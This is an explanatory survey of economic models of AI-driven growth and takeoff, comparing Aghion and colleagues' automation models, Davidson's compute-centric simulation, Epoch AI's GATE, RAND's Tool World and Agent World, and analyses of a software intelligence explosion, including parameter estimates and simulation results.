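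As α approaches 1, the loop gain rises without limit. Trammell notes that fully automating both sectors therefore always produces a Type II explosion, however fast ideas get harder to find. He thinks this could have been the paper's headline result. This result matters a good deal for the choice between channels. At r = 0.32, AI workers who only make goods produce steady growth unless A rises for some other reason, and AI workers who only do research produce growth that fades. If they do both, growth is hyperbolic. Davidson and colleagues later extended the condition to several technologies at once.

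### When the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, human work becomes the scarce input. Examples 1 and 2 then work only if capital does every task, and Example 3 fails.

The economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of those that are hard to improve rises. Aghion and colleagues build this into their models of both goods and ideas production. In a simulation of the goods sector, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and growth settles at 2% a year. Machines end up doing nearly all the tasks, yet labor still earns about two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and the automated ones are cheap.

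For research, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) F(BK, CN)

The function F combines machines and human researchers with an elasticity e that is below 1. The multipliers B and C depend on the automated share f, and C = (1−f)^(−1/(1−e)). When capital is abundant, people are the scarce input and F is close to CN, so automation has the same effect as multiplying the number of human researchers, N, by C. If e is close to 0 and machines take half the tasks, C is about 2, because the same people concentrate on half as many tasks. If e is 0.5, C is 4, because plentiful machine work also makes up for some of the human work.

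A single rise in f raises C only once, so technology eventually reaches a higher level, but its growth returns to the old rate. At e = 0.5 and r = 0.32, automating half of research eventually makes A 56% higher than it would have been, and automating 90% makes it 4.4 times as high.

The change in level can still come very fast. Automating 90% of research makes C equal to 100. If λ = 1 and the machines are already in place, TFP growth jumps from 1.5% to an annual rate of 150%, and TFP doubles in about 20 months before growth subsides. Duplicated effort and a shortage of chips would slow this considerably. Still, long-run growth is a poor measure of takeoff speed, because a model can produce a very large temporary burst of growth without any change in the long-run rate.

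The result also depends on β being positive. If β were 0, or if the elasticity were exactly 1, a single rise in research automation would permanently raise growth. With an elasticity above 1, research would not need people, so capital accumulation would produce hyperbolic growth under fairly general conditions even without new automation. This is partly why Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case.

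### Continuous automation of research

If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, C keeps growing, at the rate θ/(1−e). Long-run growth in A then gains a second term:

g(A) = [g(C) + g(N)] / β

Progress can continue even if the number of researchers is constant, because automation concentrates them on fewer and fewer tasks. In Clancy's example, the number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, and automation frees 2.3% of them each year for the remaining tasks. Each human task therefore gets 3% more labor a year, and a step up the ladder takes 23 years instead of a century. Progress depends on the speed of automation rather than its extent until the last task is automated, when growth becomes explosive.

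The formula holds only if capital grows faster than CN, so that people remain the scarce input. Aghion and colleagues say this is true for a large class of parameter values, but the condition is restrictive when β is above 1. In this model, capital grows at the same rate as output, which is g(A) plus population growth. If the number of researchers grows with the population, capital grows faster than CN only if g(A) exceeds g(C). At β = 3.1, this requires population growth to be more than 2.1 times g(C).

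If automation is faster than that, the economy runs short of machines instead of people. Growth in A then cannot exceed about half of population growth in the long run, the limit Trammell and Korinek find for full automation. With a constant population, the boost from automation eventually fades to zero. Cheaper chips or automated goods production would relax this limit by making machines more plentiful. Clancy's example avoids the limit because the difficulty of invention doubles only when technology improves tenfold, which corresponds to a β of 0.3.

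Trammell also objects that θ is set outside the model. Research tasks are automated through research, so the pace of automation could speed up or stall. Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation in both sectors depend on the economy, and find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly.

### Example 4: superintelligence

The fourth example separates cognitive tasks from physical ones. An AI system improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks, A_c, according to

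dA_c/dt = A_c^(1+φ)

If φ is above 0, A_c becomes infinite in finite time. This requires no investment, since the AI system is its own research input. Returns to research must again exceed 1, but now only for research on AI itself, where the estimates are higher than for the whole economy.

Even infinite intelligence could have only a modest direct effect on output if people or machines must still do physical tasks and cognitive work is a poor substitute for them. For example, if half of all tasks are cognitive and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would quadruple output, provided that everyone who had done cognitive work moved to physical tasks.

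Aghion and colleagues describe a second route, through research. If the rate of improvement in physical productivity is proportional to some positive power of A_c, physical productivity also explodes, and so does output. This assumes that enough thought can overcome any physical obstacle. In a footnote, they consider the alternative that physical productivity has a fixed maximum, in which case the explosion stays within cognitive work.

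### Limits to search, nature and incentives

Full automation does not guarantee an explosion if good ideas run out. A β of 1 or more rules out a Type II explosion in Examples 2 and 4. In Example 3 it only raises the share of tasks that capital must do for an explosion to occur, and the explosion in Example 1 still occurs as long as A keeps rising at all. If A had an absolute ceiling, growth in Example 1 would eventually become merely exponential.

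How high β would be for AI researchers depends on why ideas get harder to find. One explanation is that each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier. That might not hold back an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. Another is that researchers find the easy ideas first, in which case, Aghion and colleagues write, AI "would not change what is in the pond". The evidence for a high β, rising research effort per product, may also not show that ideas in general are getting harder to find. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* reports an argument that improving any one product gets harder, but that entrepreneurs then move on to new products with more room for improvement.

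Physical laws limit some tasks even when machines do them. Power plants, for example, cannot exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows. If such tasks are essential, unlimited productivity elsewhere does not produce unlimited output, which undermines the Type II results. Computing is a discouraging precedent. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

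Scarce land and minerals are a milder constraint, at least for now. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If it stayed at 5%, with an elasticity of 1, growth in Example 1 would no longer accelerate forever, but output would grow 20 times as fast as TFP, or 30% a year when TFP grows by 1.5%. Automating both sectors would still lead to hyperbolic growth, since α would be 0.95 and rf would only have to exceed 0.05. Growth would slow only if resources became a much larger share of the economy.

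The first three examples also assume a constant saving rate. Benzell, a second reviewer quoted in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, objects that automation moves income from young people, who save out of their wages, to retirees, who spend. In some models, saving then falls so far that output ends up lower. But Trammell and Korinek find that investors with standard preferences and a long horizon would not cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration in Example 1. How saving responds to automation therefore depends on who owns the AI workers.

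Automation could also weaken research by reducing the incentive to do it. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues divide innovation into two stages, the first done by machines and the second by people. The faster the machines work, the sooner a new invention displaces the last one, and the less a human researcher can earn from it. In the limit, people stop doing research and growth falls to zero. This result does not hold if AI can also do the second stage. It may also fail if speeding up the first stage costs money, because nobody would pay to speed up a process that no longer produced profitable inventions.

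## Takeoff simulations: Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE

The explosion conditions of Aghion and colleagues take the automated share of tasks as given. Forecasting takeoff speed also requires modeling when AI workers become able to do each task, how many of them the world's chips can run, and how much computing power goes to other uses. A simulation can track all three year by year. Tom Davidson built an early one for *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Cunningham and colleagues name this report and the paper by Aghion and colleagues as the foundation of the economics of AI systems that improve AI.

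### From investment to research and back

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model measures AI progress by the largest training run, the computation in which an AI system learns from data before anyone puts it to work. It measures the run in effective compute, which counts an operation twice if better software makes it twice as useful:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

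The growth rates of the three factors add together. Software research raises the first factor, hardware research raises the second, and investors decide the third.

The loop starts when investors "wake up" to the value of AI, once it can do a few percent of cognitive tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles every three years, and the share of chips used for the largest training run grows to about a tenth within a few years. Larger runs produce systems that can do more tasks. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 software, a run of 10^32 operations would produce AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 would produce AI that can do all of them.

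The evidence for this 10,000-fold gap is weak. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggest a gap of about 100-fold. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be needed, which would imply a gap of nearly 100,000-fold. Davidson considered any gap from 10-fold to 100-million-fold possible.

AI workers take over tasks in goods production, hardware research and software research. The number of copies is rarely the limit, and research is held back far more by the tasks that AI cannot yet do. Hardware that performs 10^36 operations in a four-month training run performs about 10^29 a second. If an AI worker needs 10^16 operations a second, that hardware can run ten trillion of them, while only tens of thousands of people worked on software for leading AI systems. In the model, AI workers in software research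 can use up to about a fifth of the world's computing power.

Automating some tasks multiplies output, or research input, by a factor C, which comes from Aghion and colleagues. Davidson sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.67, so with unlimited AI workers C is 1/(1−f)³, where f is the fraction of tasks automated. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output or research input by up to 8. Other tasks always need machines, which limits the gains. Without more equipment, unlimited AI workers would raise world output about sixfold but hardware research about a hundredfold. Davidson calls these figures a wild guess. Software research is limited by compute for experiments instead of equipment, and the later AI Futures Project model also includes this limit.

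The three uses feed back differently. More goods production means more money for chips, whereas research raises software efficiency and operations per dollar directly. Both kinds of research follow the idea production function. With λ = 1, integrating that function makes a technology's level proportional to all past research input raised to the power 1/β, which is then equal to r. Davidson's fit to historical data gives five doublings of operations per dollar for each doubling of cumulative hardware research, so r = 5 and β = 0.2. For software, r is 1.25 and β is 0.8. (The simulation also includes a penalty for parallel work, a λ below 1.)

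In Davidson's model, AI workers do research only on chips and AI software, not on medicines, materials or anything else that would raise general TFP. Davidson takes population and TFP growth as given, and without AI they raise world output by about 3% a year.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough AI workers to replace everyone who does the tasks. If firms used AI wherever it was profitable, AI at the starting point would add about $10 trillion a year to world output. But the definition does not require firms to use it, so takeoff can end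 before most jobs have changed.

Epoch AI coded the model, and anyone can run it with their own numbers on the website *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The main forecast comes from 10,000 runs, each using parameter values drawn at random from ranges between a conservative and an aggressive value.

| Percentile | Takeoff in years, all cognitive tasks | Takeoff in years, tasks in chip and software research | Davidson's own estimate, all cognitive tasks |
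|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

The simulated figures assume that full automation arrives before 2100. Davidson's own estimate has wider tails because the model leaves out sudden jumps in capability, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in deploying AI and gathering data, which would lengthen it.

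Takeoff takes about five years with every parameter at its best guess, but the median across runs with randomly sampled parameters is about two years shorter. One year of the difference arises because the runs exclude cases in which AI could already have automated a noticeable part of the economy in 2023, which removes many of the widest training gaps. The other arises because some runs make chip and software research easier to automate than other work. In those runs, AI already does most of the research that improves it by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

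### How much of the speed comes from research

A simplified version of Davidson's model, without automation, crosses the ten-thousandfold gap in about eight years. Of the four orders of magnitude, one comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. At Davidson's growth rates, rising world spending on chips adds 0.8 and software research adds 1.1, which leaves about 1.1 for hardware research. Spending, including the training run's larger share of chips, therefore accounts for nearly half of the progress, and each kind of research accounts for a little over a quarter.

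Hardware research contributes this little despite its high returns because it accumulates slowly. Its cumulative total was growing by only about 5% a year. If annual spending suddenly began to grow by 17% a year, the total's annual growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%.

The full model, which has more bottlenecks, takes about 12 years with automation switched off and about 5 years with it on. Davidson found that a simple calculation gives nearly the same ratio. Let x be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do. Without automation, x falls at a constant speed of 1, so going from 0.8 to 0 takes 0.8 units of time. With automation, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and the speed rises to 1/x. The time is then the integral of x from 0 to 0.8, or 0.32, which is 2.5 times shorter.

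This comparison turns off automation in both goods production and research, so it does not isolate the effect of automating research. The model's growth rates during takeoff give a better idea of how the two kinds of automation compare. The table shows median doubling times in the years before AI can do every cognitive task.

| Years before full automation | Operations per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
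|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

If training takes a constant share of world output, these three growth rates add up to the growth rate of the largest training run. World output then supplies only 13% to 20% of the total in the last five years, and research on chips and software supplies the rest. These shares are rough because the medians in the three columns can come from different simulation runs, but research is clearly the main source of progress at the end of Davidson's takeoff. When AI does no work, spending is the largest single source.

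Changing one parameter at a time gives similar results. The training needed for full automation and the size of the gap matter most. The next four parameters all concern research: the penalty for parallel work, the returns to software research, how easy AI research is to automate compared with other work, and how much the tasks still done by people hold research back. If these four turned out to make research automation weak, takeoff would move back toward the 12-year case.

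### What has happened since 2023

Across the random runs, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work was 2043. Some researchers thought training requirements about 100,000 times lower were more plausible. Under that assumption, the median date was late 2033 and the median takeoff lasted 1.7 years. In the best-guess case, help from less capable AI systems brought full automation forward by about six years.

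Investment has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. The report put AI investment in the tens of billions of dollars a year and assumed that spending on chips would double every three years, which would have meant little more than one doubling by now. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If spending and operations per dollar each double every three years, the computing power bought worldwide grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, but the actual stock has been growing by a factor of 3.3.

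Software has also improved faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed that its efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, though most measurements at the time gave one to two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. This is a narrow measure, and the rate may not hold for the most capable systems. But Davidson had calculated that faster software progress would bring full automation two to five years earlier and shorten takeoff.

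However, early investment does not necessarily make takeoff faster. The largest training run can expand to use most of the available chips only once. If this happens before AI can do 20% of tasks, the increase makes takeoff start sooner but cannot also speed it up once it has started. It is also hard to tell whether takeoff in Davidson's sense has begun because, as Davidson expected, the share of tasks AI could readily automate is difficult to measure.

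Evidence on the research loop was still mixed in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%, and that this effect was growing. The effect would need to reach 15% for progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs. Takeoff in Davidson's model can start below that threshold because spending and human research also keep growing.

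### GATE: research paid for out of output

Davidson described the model's investment rules as "hacky", since they fix how fast spending rises regardless of whether the investment is profitable. *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025), instead calculates the investment that would be best for consumers. An imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI systems and running AI workers. The simulation searches for the plan with the highest value of present and future consumption, counting later consumption for less.

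The model has three modules. In the AI development module, investment produces effective compute. Chips cost more the faster their stock expands, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better software improves every existing chip, but better hardware improves only new ones. Both technologies follow the idea production function until they approach physical limits, with research spending in dollars as R. (GATE writes φ for β.)

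In GATE's automation module, as in Davidson's model, training compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Inference compute determines how many AI workers do each of them. A trained system is nonrival, because any number of AI workers can run it, so training compute resembles research more than capital. The planner can partly substitute one use of compute for the other. Suppose a task normally requires a training run of 10^31 operations and the largest run so far is 10^30. Under GATE's more pessimistic trade-off, AI workers can still do the task, but each needs 100 times the usual inference compute.

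The macroeconomic module turns this labor into output:

Y = A K^α T^(1−α−μ) F^μ

T combines the work done on all labor tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between them. AI workers and people are perfect substitutes in tasks that AI can do. F is inputs such as land that investment cannot increase, and μ is their share. A is TFP, which GATE holds constant. Epoch AI still holds it constant in the current documentation, but promises a more realistic treatment in future versions.

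AI workers in GATE therefore belong to the capital channel. Even the model's chip and software research does not employ them directly. The planner funds that research from economic output, so AI workers speed it up only by raising output. In Davidson's model, ten times as many AI workers could raise research input at once, but in GATE research input rises only when the planner spends more on it. Potlogea and Ho (2025) note in *AI and explosive growth redux* that software efficiency in GATE could rise by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. GATE therefore cannot produce an explosion of software progress with little economic growth, which other models allow.

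*GATE* keeps TFP constant partly for mathematical convenience. If AI could raise TFP, growth would be hyperbolic under many parameter values, and the planner could not compare plans that all yield infinite consumption. *GATE* acknowledges that this assumption may make its growth estimates too low. With constant TFP, growth levels off after full automation, much as in Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workforce calculation.

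### What GATE's research option changes

GATE's optional "R&D wedge" represents the fact that a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries and so invests too little in research. With a wedge of 10, $10 spent on chip and software research has the effect of $1. Epoch AI notes that this also reduces the benefit to society, which makes the option a harsher test than the theory requires. The wedge does not put AI workers into research or let them raise TFP.

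In the default run, without the wedge, Potlogea and Ho report that world output grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI does between 50% and 70%. In the second run they report, the wedge is 10, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and people whose work AI takes over never move to other tasks. Growth is then 12% when AI does 40% of tasks, and it still passes 30% around full automation.

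The second run changes three things at once, so it does not show how much of the slowdown comes from weaker research. Investment levels provide some indirect evidence. In the default run, the planner spends 24% of world output on AI in 2025, about $25 trillion. The wedge alone barely changes this share, but adding investors' uncertainty lowers it to about 15%. Research is probably only a small part of the initial spending, so most of it would go to chips. GATE's rapid early growth therefore appears to depend more on building AI workers than on finding better ways to build them.

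Actual AI investment is about a twenty-fifth of the $25 trillion, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They are unsure why optimal investment in the model is so much higher than actual spending, and suggest that the world may be investing too little, that the model may leave out something investors can see, or both. Epoch AI conceded in its announcement that the model omits the robots that AI workers would need for many tasks. The economist Ben Golub wrote in a review for Epoch AI that the assumptions about the cost of expanding the chip stock are also open to dispute.

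Potlogea and Ho draw only a qualitative conclusion, that large growth effects do not require full automation. When human tasks are harder to replace, the acceleration comes later but usually still happens.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI workers replace them. In Tool World, people do all the work:

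Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

AI tools make each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, and this affects output only by raising A. In Agent World, AI workers join both production and research. Writing N for their number and ω for the output of one AI worker relative to a person,

Y = K^α [A (L + ωN)]^(1−α)

The value of ω is between 1 and 10. The number of AI workers is N = χK_c, where K_c is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of AI workers each unit supports. This is the H × S formula in different notation. Society invests between 0.3% and 10% of GDP in computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year.

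Only Agent World has what Sytsma calls self-replication. From a date between 2026 and 2030, χ rises as hardware gets cheaper:

χ(t) = χ₀ (price in 2025 / price at t)^η

The price falls by a factor of 26 by 2045. Each unit of hardware then supports 26 times as many AI workers with η = 1, the highest value, and 1.4 times as many with η = 0.1. Investment in hardware already adds AI workers without this term. In effect, the term raises software efficiency without anyone having to pay for or discover the improvement.

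Research in both worlds raises A through an idea production function with λ = 1. In Agent World, one AI researcher is worth between 1 and as many as 20 human ones. The returns to research are unclear, because the report gives A an exponent of 0.45 in its equation but describes the exponent as a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the equation is right, β is 0.55 and r is 1.8. If the exponent should be negative, as the description implies, β is 1.45 and r is 0.69. Automated research can sustain accelerating growth by itself in the first case but not in the second. (In Agent World, the exponent also shifts by up to 0.03 as AI workers take over research.)

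Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain parameters at random and using the same starting conditions for both worlds. The baseline without AI grows by 1.8% a year. Tool World grows by 2.0% and Agent World by 5.8% on average, with a median of 4.6% for Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with extreme growth pull up this average. At the median growth rates, the ratio would be about 1.7. In 2% of the runs, AI workers are so few and so inefficient that Agent World ends up slightly behind.

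The number of AI workers per unit of hardware has the largest effect on the gap between the worlds. The share of GDP invested in hardware and the productivity of AI workers in research also matter considerably. AI workers' productivity in ordinary production matters much less. This suggests that research is important to the result, although Sytsma also tested a wider range of values for research productivity.

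Sytsma finds that Agent World's growth advantage exceeds 25 percentage points by 2045 when AI workers make up at least 90% of researchers, but is small when they make up less than a quarter. Sytsma interprets this as a threshold, with partial automation of research bringing only a fraction of the benefit. But the simulations do not vary the AI share of research on its own. A run with cheap AI workers and heavy investment in hardware has both a high AI share in research and a huge production workforce, so the pattern could appear even if most of the extra growth came through the capital channel.

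### Obstacles to comparing the three

| | Davidson | GATE | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Growth of world output in each year | Average GDP growth of an advanced economy, 2025–2045 |
| Work that AI workers can do | Rises with training compute | Rises with training compute | Everything, from 2025 (Agent World) |
| AI workers in research | On chips and AI software | None | On all technology |
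| General TFP | Grows at a given rate | Constant | Depends on human and AI research |
| Investment | Follows fixed rules | Chosen by a planner | Fixed shares, drawn at random |

Davidson's takeoff of about three years describes what AI could do, while the other two models forecast output. Davidson's simulation also produces output figures. In the median case, two years before full automation, world output doubles every 2.4 years, or grows about 33% a year. This rate is not directly comparable with Sytsma's 5.8%, which is an average over 20 years in which most runs start slowly and some end with very fast growth.

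The models also differ in when human work stops being a bottleneck. In Davidson's model and GATE, tasks that AI cannot yet do limit output, so the timing of growth depends on a guess about training requirements. In Agent World, AI workers can do any job from the first year, and the timing of growth depends only on when there are enough of them.

Investment may matter even more. GATE's planner starts by spending 24% of world output on AI, whereas Sytsma allows at most 10% of GDP for computing hardware. GATE predicts much faster growth than Sytsma even though GATE's AI workers do no research, but the difference in spending could easily hide a large effect of research. None of the three headline comparisons isolates that effect, which would require running a simulation twice with the same investment, once with AI workers in research and once without them.

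## More AI researchers from better software on a fixed stock of chips

The simulations combine the effects of copying researchers and of investment, but a model with a fixed stock of chips isolates the effect of copying. No capital accumulates in this model, but the number of AI researchers can still grow because better software lets each chip run more of them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way a "software intelligence explosion". Such an explosion would need no new factories or power stations, so AI systems could improve enormously before economic output changed much.

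### The condition for acceleration

Let A stand for software efficiency here instead of TFP, so that a stock of chips, H, runs HA AI workers. If they do all the research on AI software, research input R equals HA, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ (HA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ H^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since H is constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Better software adds researchers, which speeds up progress through the exponent λ, but it also uses up the easier discoveries, which slows progress through β. Growth accelerates only if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Doubling the number of chips, H, multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ at every level of A but doesn't change whether growth accelerates.

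Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. They start with one researcher, and the first doubling of software efficiency needs two papers. The same hardware then runs two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Progress speeds up when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

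In the equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. The table uses λ = 1 and a first doubling time of 30 days.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 36 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Third | 42 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fourth | 50 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fifth | 60 days | 30 days | 12 days |
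| Tenth | 143 days | 30 days | 4 days |
| First ten together | 738 days | 300 days | 131 days |

At r = 1.5, A becomes infinite after 145 days. At r = 0.8, growth slows over time, but software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about two years. Takeoff can therefore be fast even when r is below 1, if it starts fast. Duplicated effort narrows the gap between these cases. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.5, A becomes infinite after 275 days instead of 145.

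### Starting speed and the limits of software

The length of the first doubling depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run at first. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading AI system in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. The world then had perhaps a few hundred thousand people doing AI research, most of whom did not work on the most capable systems.

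But the first AI systems to match expert researchers may be very slow or expensive. If a copy needs thousands of seconds of computation to equal one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which had been doubling roughly every six months, would at first double every month or two, which is three to six times as fast.

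*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates such an explosion with randomly drawn parameters. According to a comparison by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, its central value of r is 1.2, and its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. The formula above gives an idea of how wide this range is. Suppose again that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 30 days:

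- With r at 0.4, software efficiency doubles three times in the first year, against twice in an ordinary year.
- With r at 1.2, the first ten doublings take about six months. At the old pace they would have taken five years.
- With r at 3.6, the equation reaches infinity in 76 days.

These figures assume that r stays constant, but it has to fall eventually, because there is a limit to how much software can improve the performance of a fixed set of chips. The human brain gives a rough idea of how much improvement is possible. Eth and Davidson estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations from birth to productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10^26. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would therefore make training about a hundred times more efficient, a gain of about seven doublings. Eth and Davidson expect the gap to be larger by the time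 AI can do all AI research, since training runs keep growing.

Software might also surpass the brain. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people to estimate by how much, and had others review the results. One of the two researchers later conceded, in a comment on the paper, that the simulation should have used a much wider range for the limit on software improvement and given more weight to very dramatic explosions. Raising the limit makes an explosion larger but barely lengthens it. In the r = 1.5 case, the first seven doublings take 117 days, and all later ones together take 29.

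### Estimates of r for software

When research input and software efficiency both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Researchers usually measure efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and research input by the number of people in the field. Eth and Davidson report estimates of r for five kinds of software from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Tadepalli lists two more from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025).

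| Software | r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
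| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |

All of these are well above the economy-wide estimate of 0.32. The estimates for chess engines, linear programming and logic solvers are less relevant to current AI because they mostly do not use deep learning, the training of large neural networks that today's AI systems depend on. The reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computation. The central estimates for the remaining fields, computer vision and language models, are above 1, but the ranges for vision extend well below 1.

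Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4. They advise treating this figure with especially great caution.

They then adjust the estimates for AI upward. The gains from better training methods multiply with the gains from improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and tools that let a model work as an agent, and counting both might double r. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. These adjustments give a range of roughly 1 to 4. Holding the chips fixed lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, mainly because researchers could not keep running more and larger experiments. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these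 conditions at 30% to 60%, though they hesitate to give a number.

### From human researchers to copies

The historical estimates come from a period when researchers' supply of chips kept growing. Each new scale of computing probably made some fairly easy discoveries possible, since nobody had yet designed algorithms for it. With a fixed stock of chips, this source of easy progress would run out, so β could be higher than those estimates.

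Some evidence suggests that past gains in AI efficiency depended heavily on scale. In a 2025 study that Tadepalli describes, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. An AI workforce on fixed chips could keep using the innovations already found, but we should not expect it to find new ones at the historical rate.

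Most of the estimates also measure the efficiency of training AI models, whereas the number of AI workers depends on the efficiency of running them. If an innovation lets a language model half the size perform equally well, for example, running it takes half as much computation, but training it takes only a quarter, because the smaller model needs half as much data and half the computation for each piece of data. If all progress were of this kind, the r for running AI workers would be half the r for training them, and even the 1.9 for language models would fall just below 1. The true correction is probably smaller, because other innovations reduce the computation needed to run models without reducing the computation needed to train them. For image recognition, OpenAI found that efficiency doubled at almost the same rate for both, every 15 months for running and every 16 for training.

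In the other direction, Eth and Davidson expect less duplicated effort among AI researchers than among people, which would raise λ. For example, an AI researcher could write a plan and copy itself, so every copy would already know the plan and its part in it. The chips could also run fewer copies at a higher speed, which would help when one research step has to wait for another.

### Acceleration without a finite end date

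The equation reaches infinity whenever r is above 1, but this depends on its particular form. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces it with a general rule, dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress can depend on A in any way. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 in both notations, but an r of 1.5 here corresponds to 1.33 in Ord's if λ = 1.) Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. The time needed to reach infinity is

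t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level of A to infinity

If this integral is infinite, A remains finite at every date, even if its growth rate keeps rising, as it does under the rule dA/dt = A log A. Here A's growth rate is log A, so log A grows exponentially. Ord suggests that this rule could apply if A counts researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. But only a narrow set of rules makes A grow faster than exponentially while remaining finite at every date, and either duplicated effort or harder ideas could slow growth to less than exponential.

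The delay in the feedback loop makes such growth much more likely. Before an improvement can help research, a developer has to test it, train a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. A differential equation leaves out this delay. If the generation time is always two months, the loop can run only six times a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by any date. A can still grow faster than exponentially if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

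Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A rises without limit as the rounds continue. The first condition is harder to meet. If the first round takes two months and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds take 20 months in total. But if round n takes 2/n months (two months, one month, two thirds of a month and so on), the total time has no limit and A never becomes infinite, however much each round adds.

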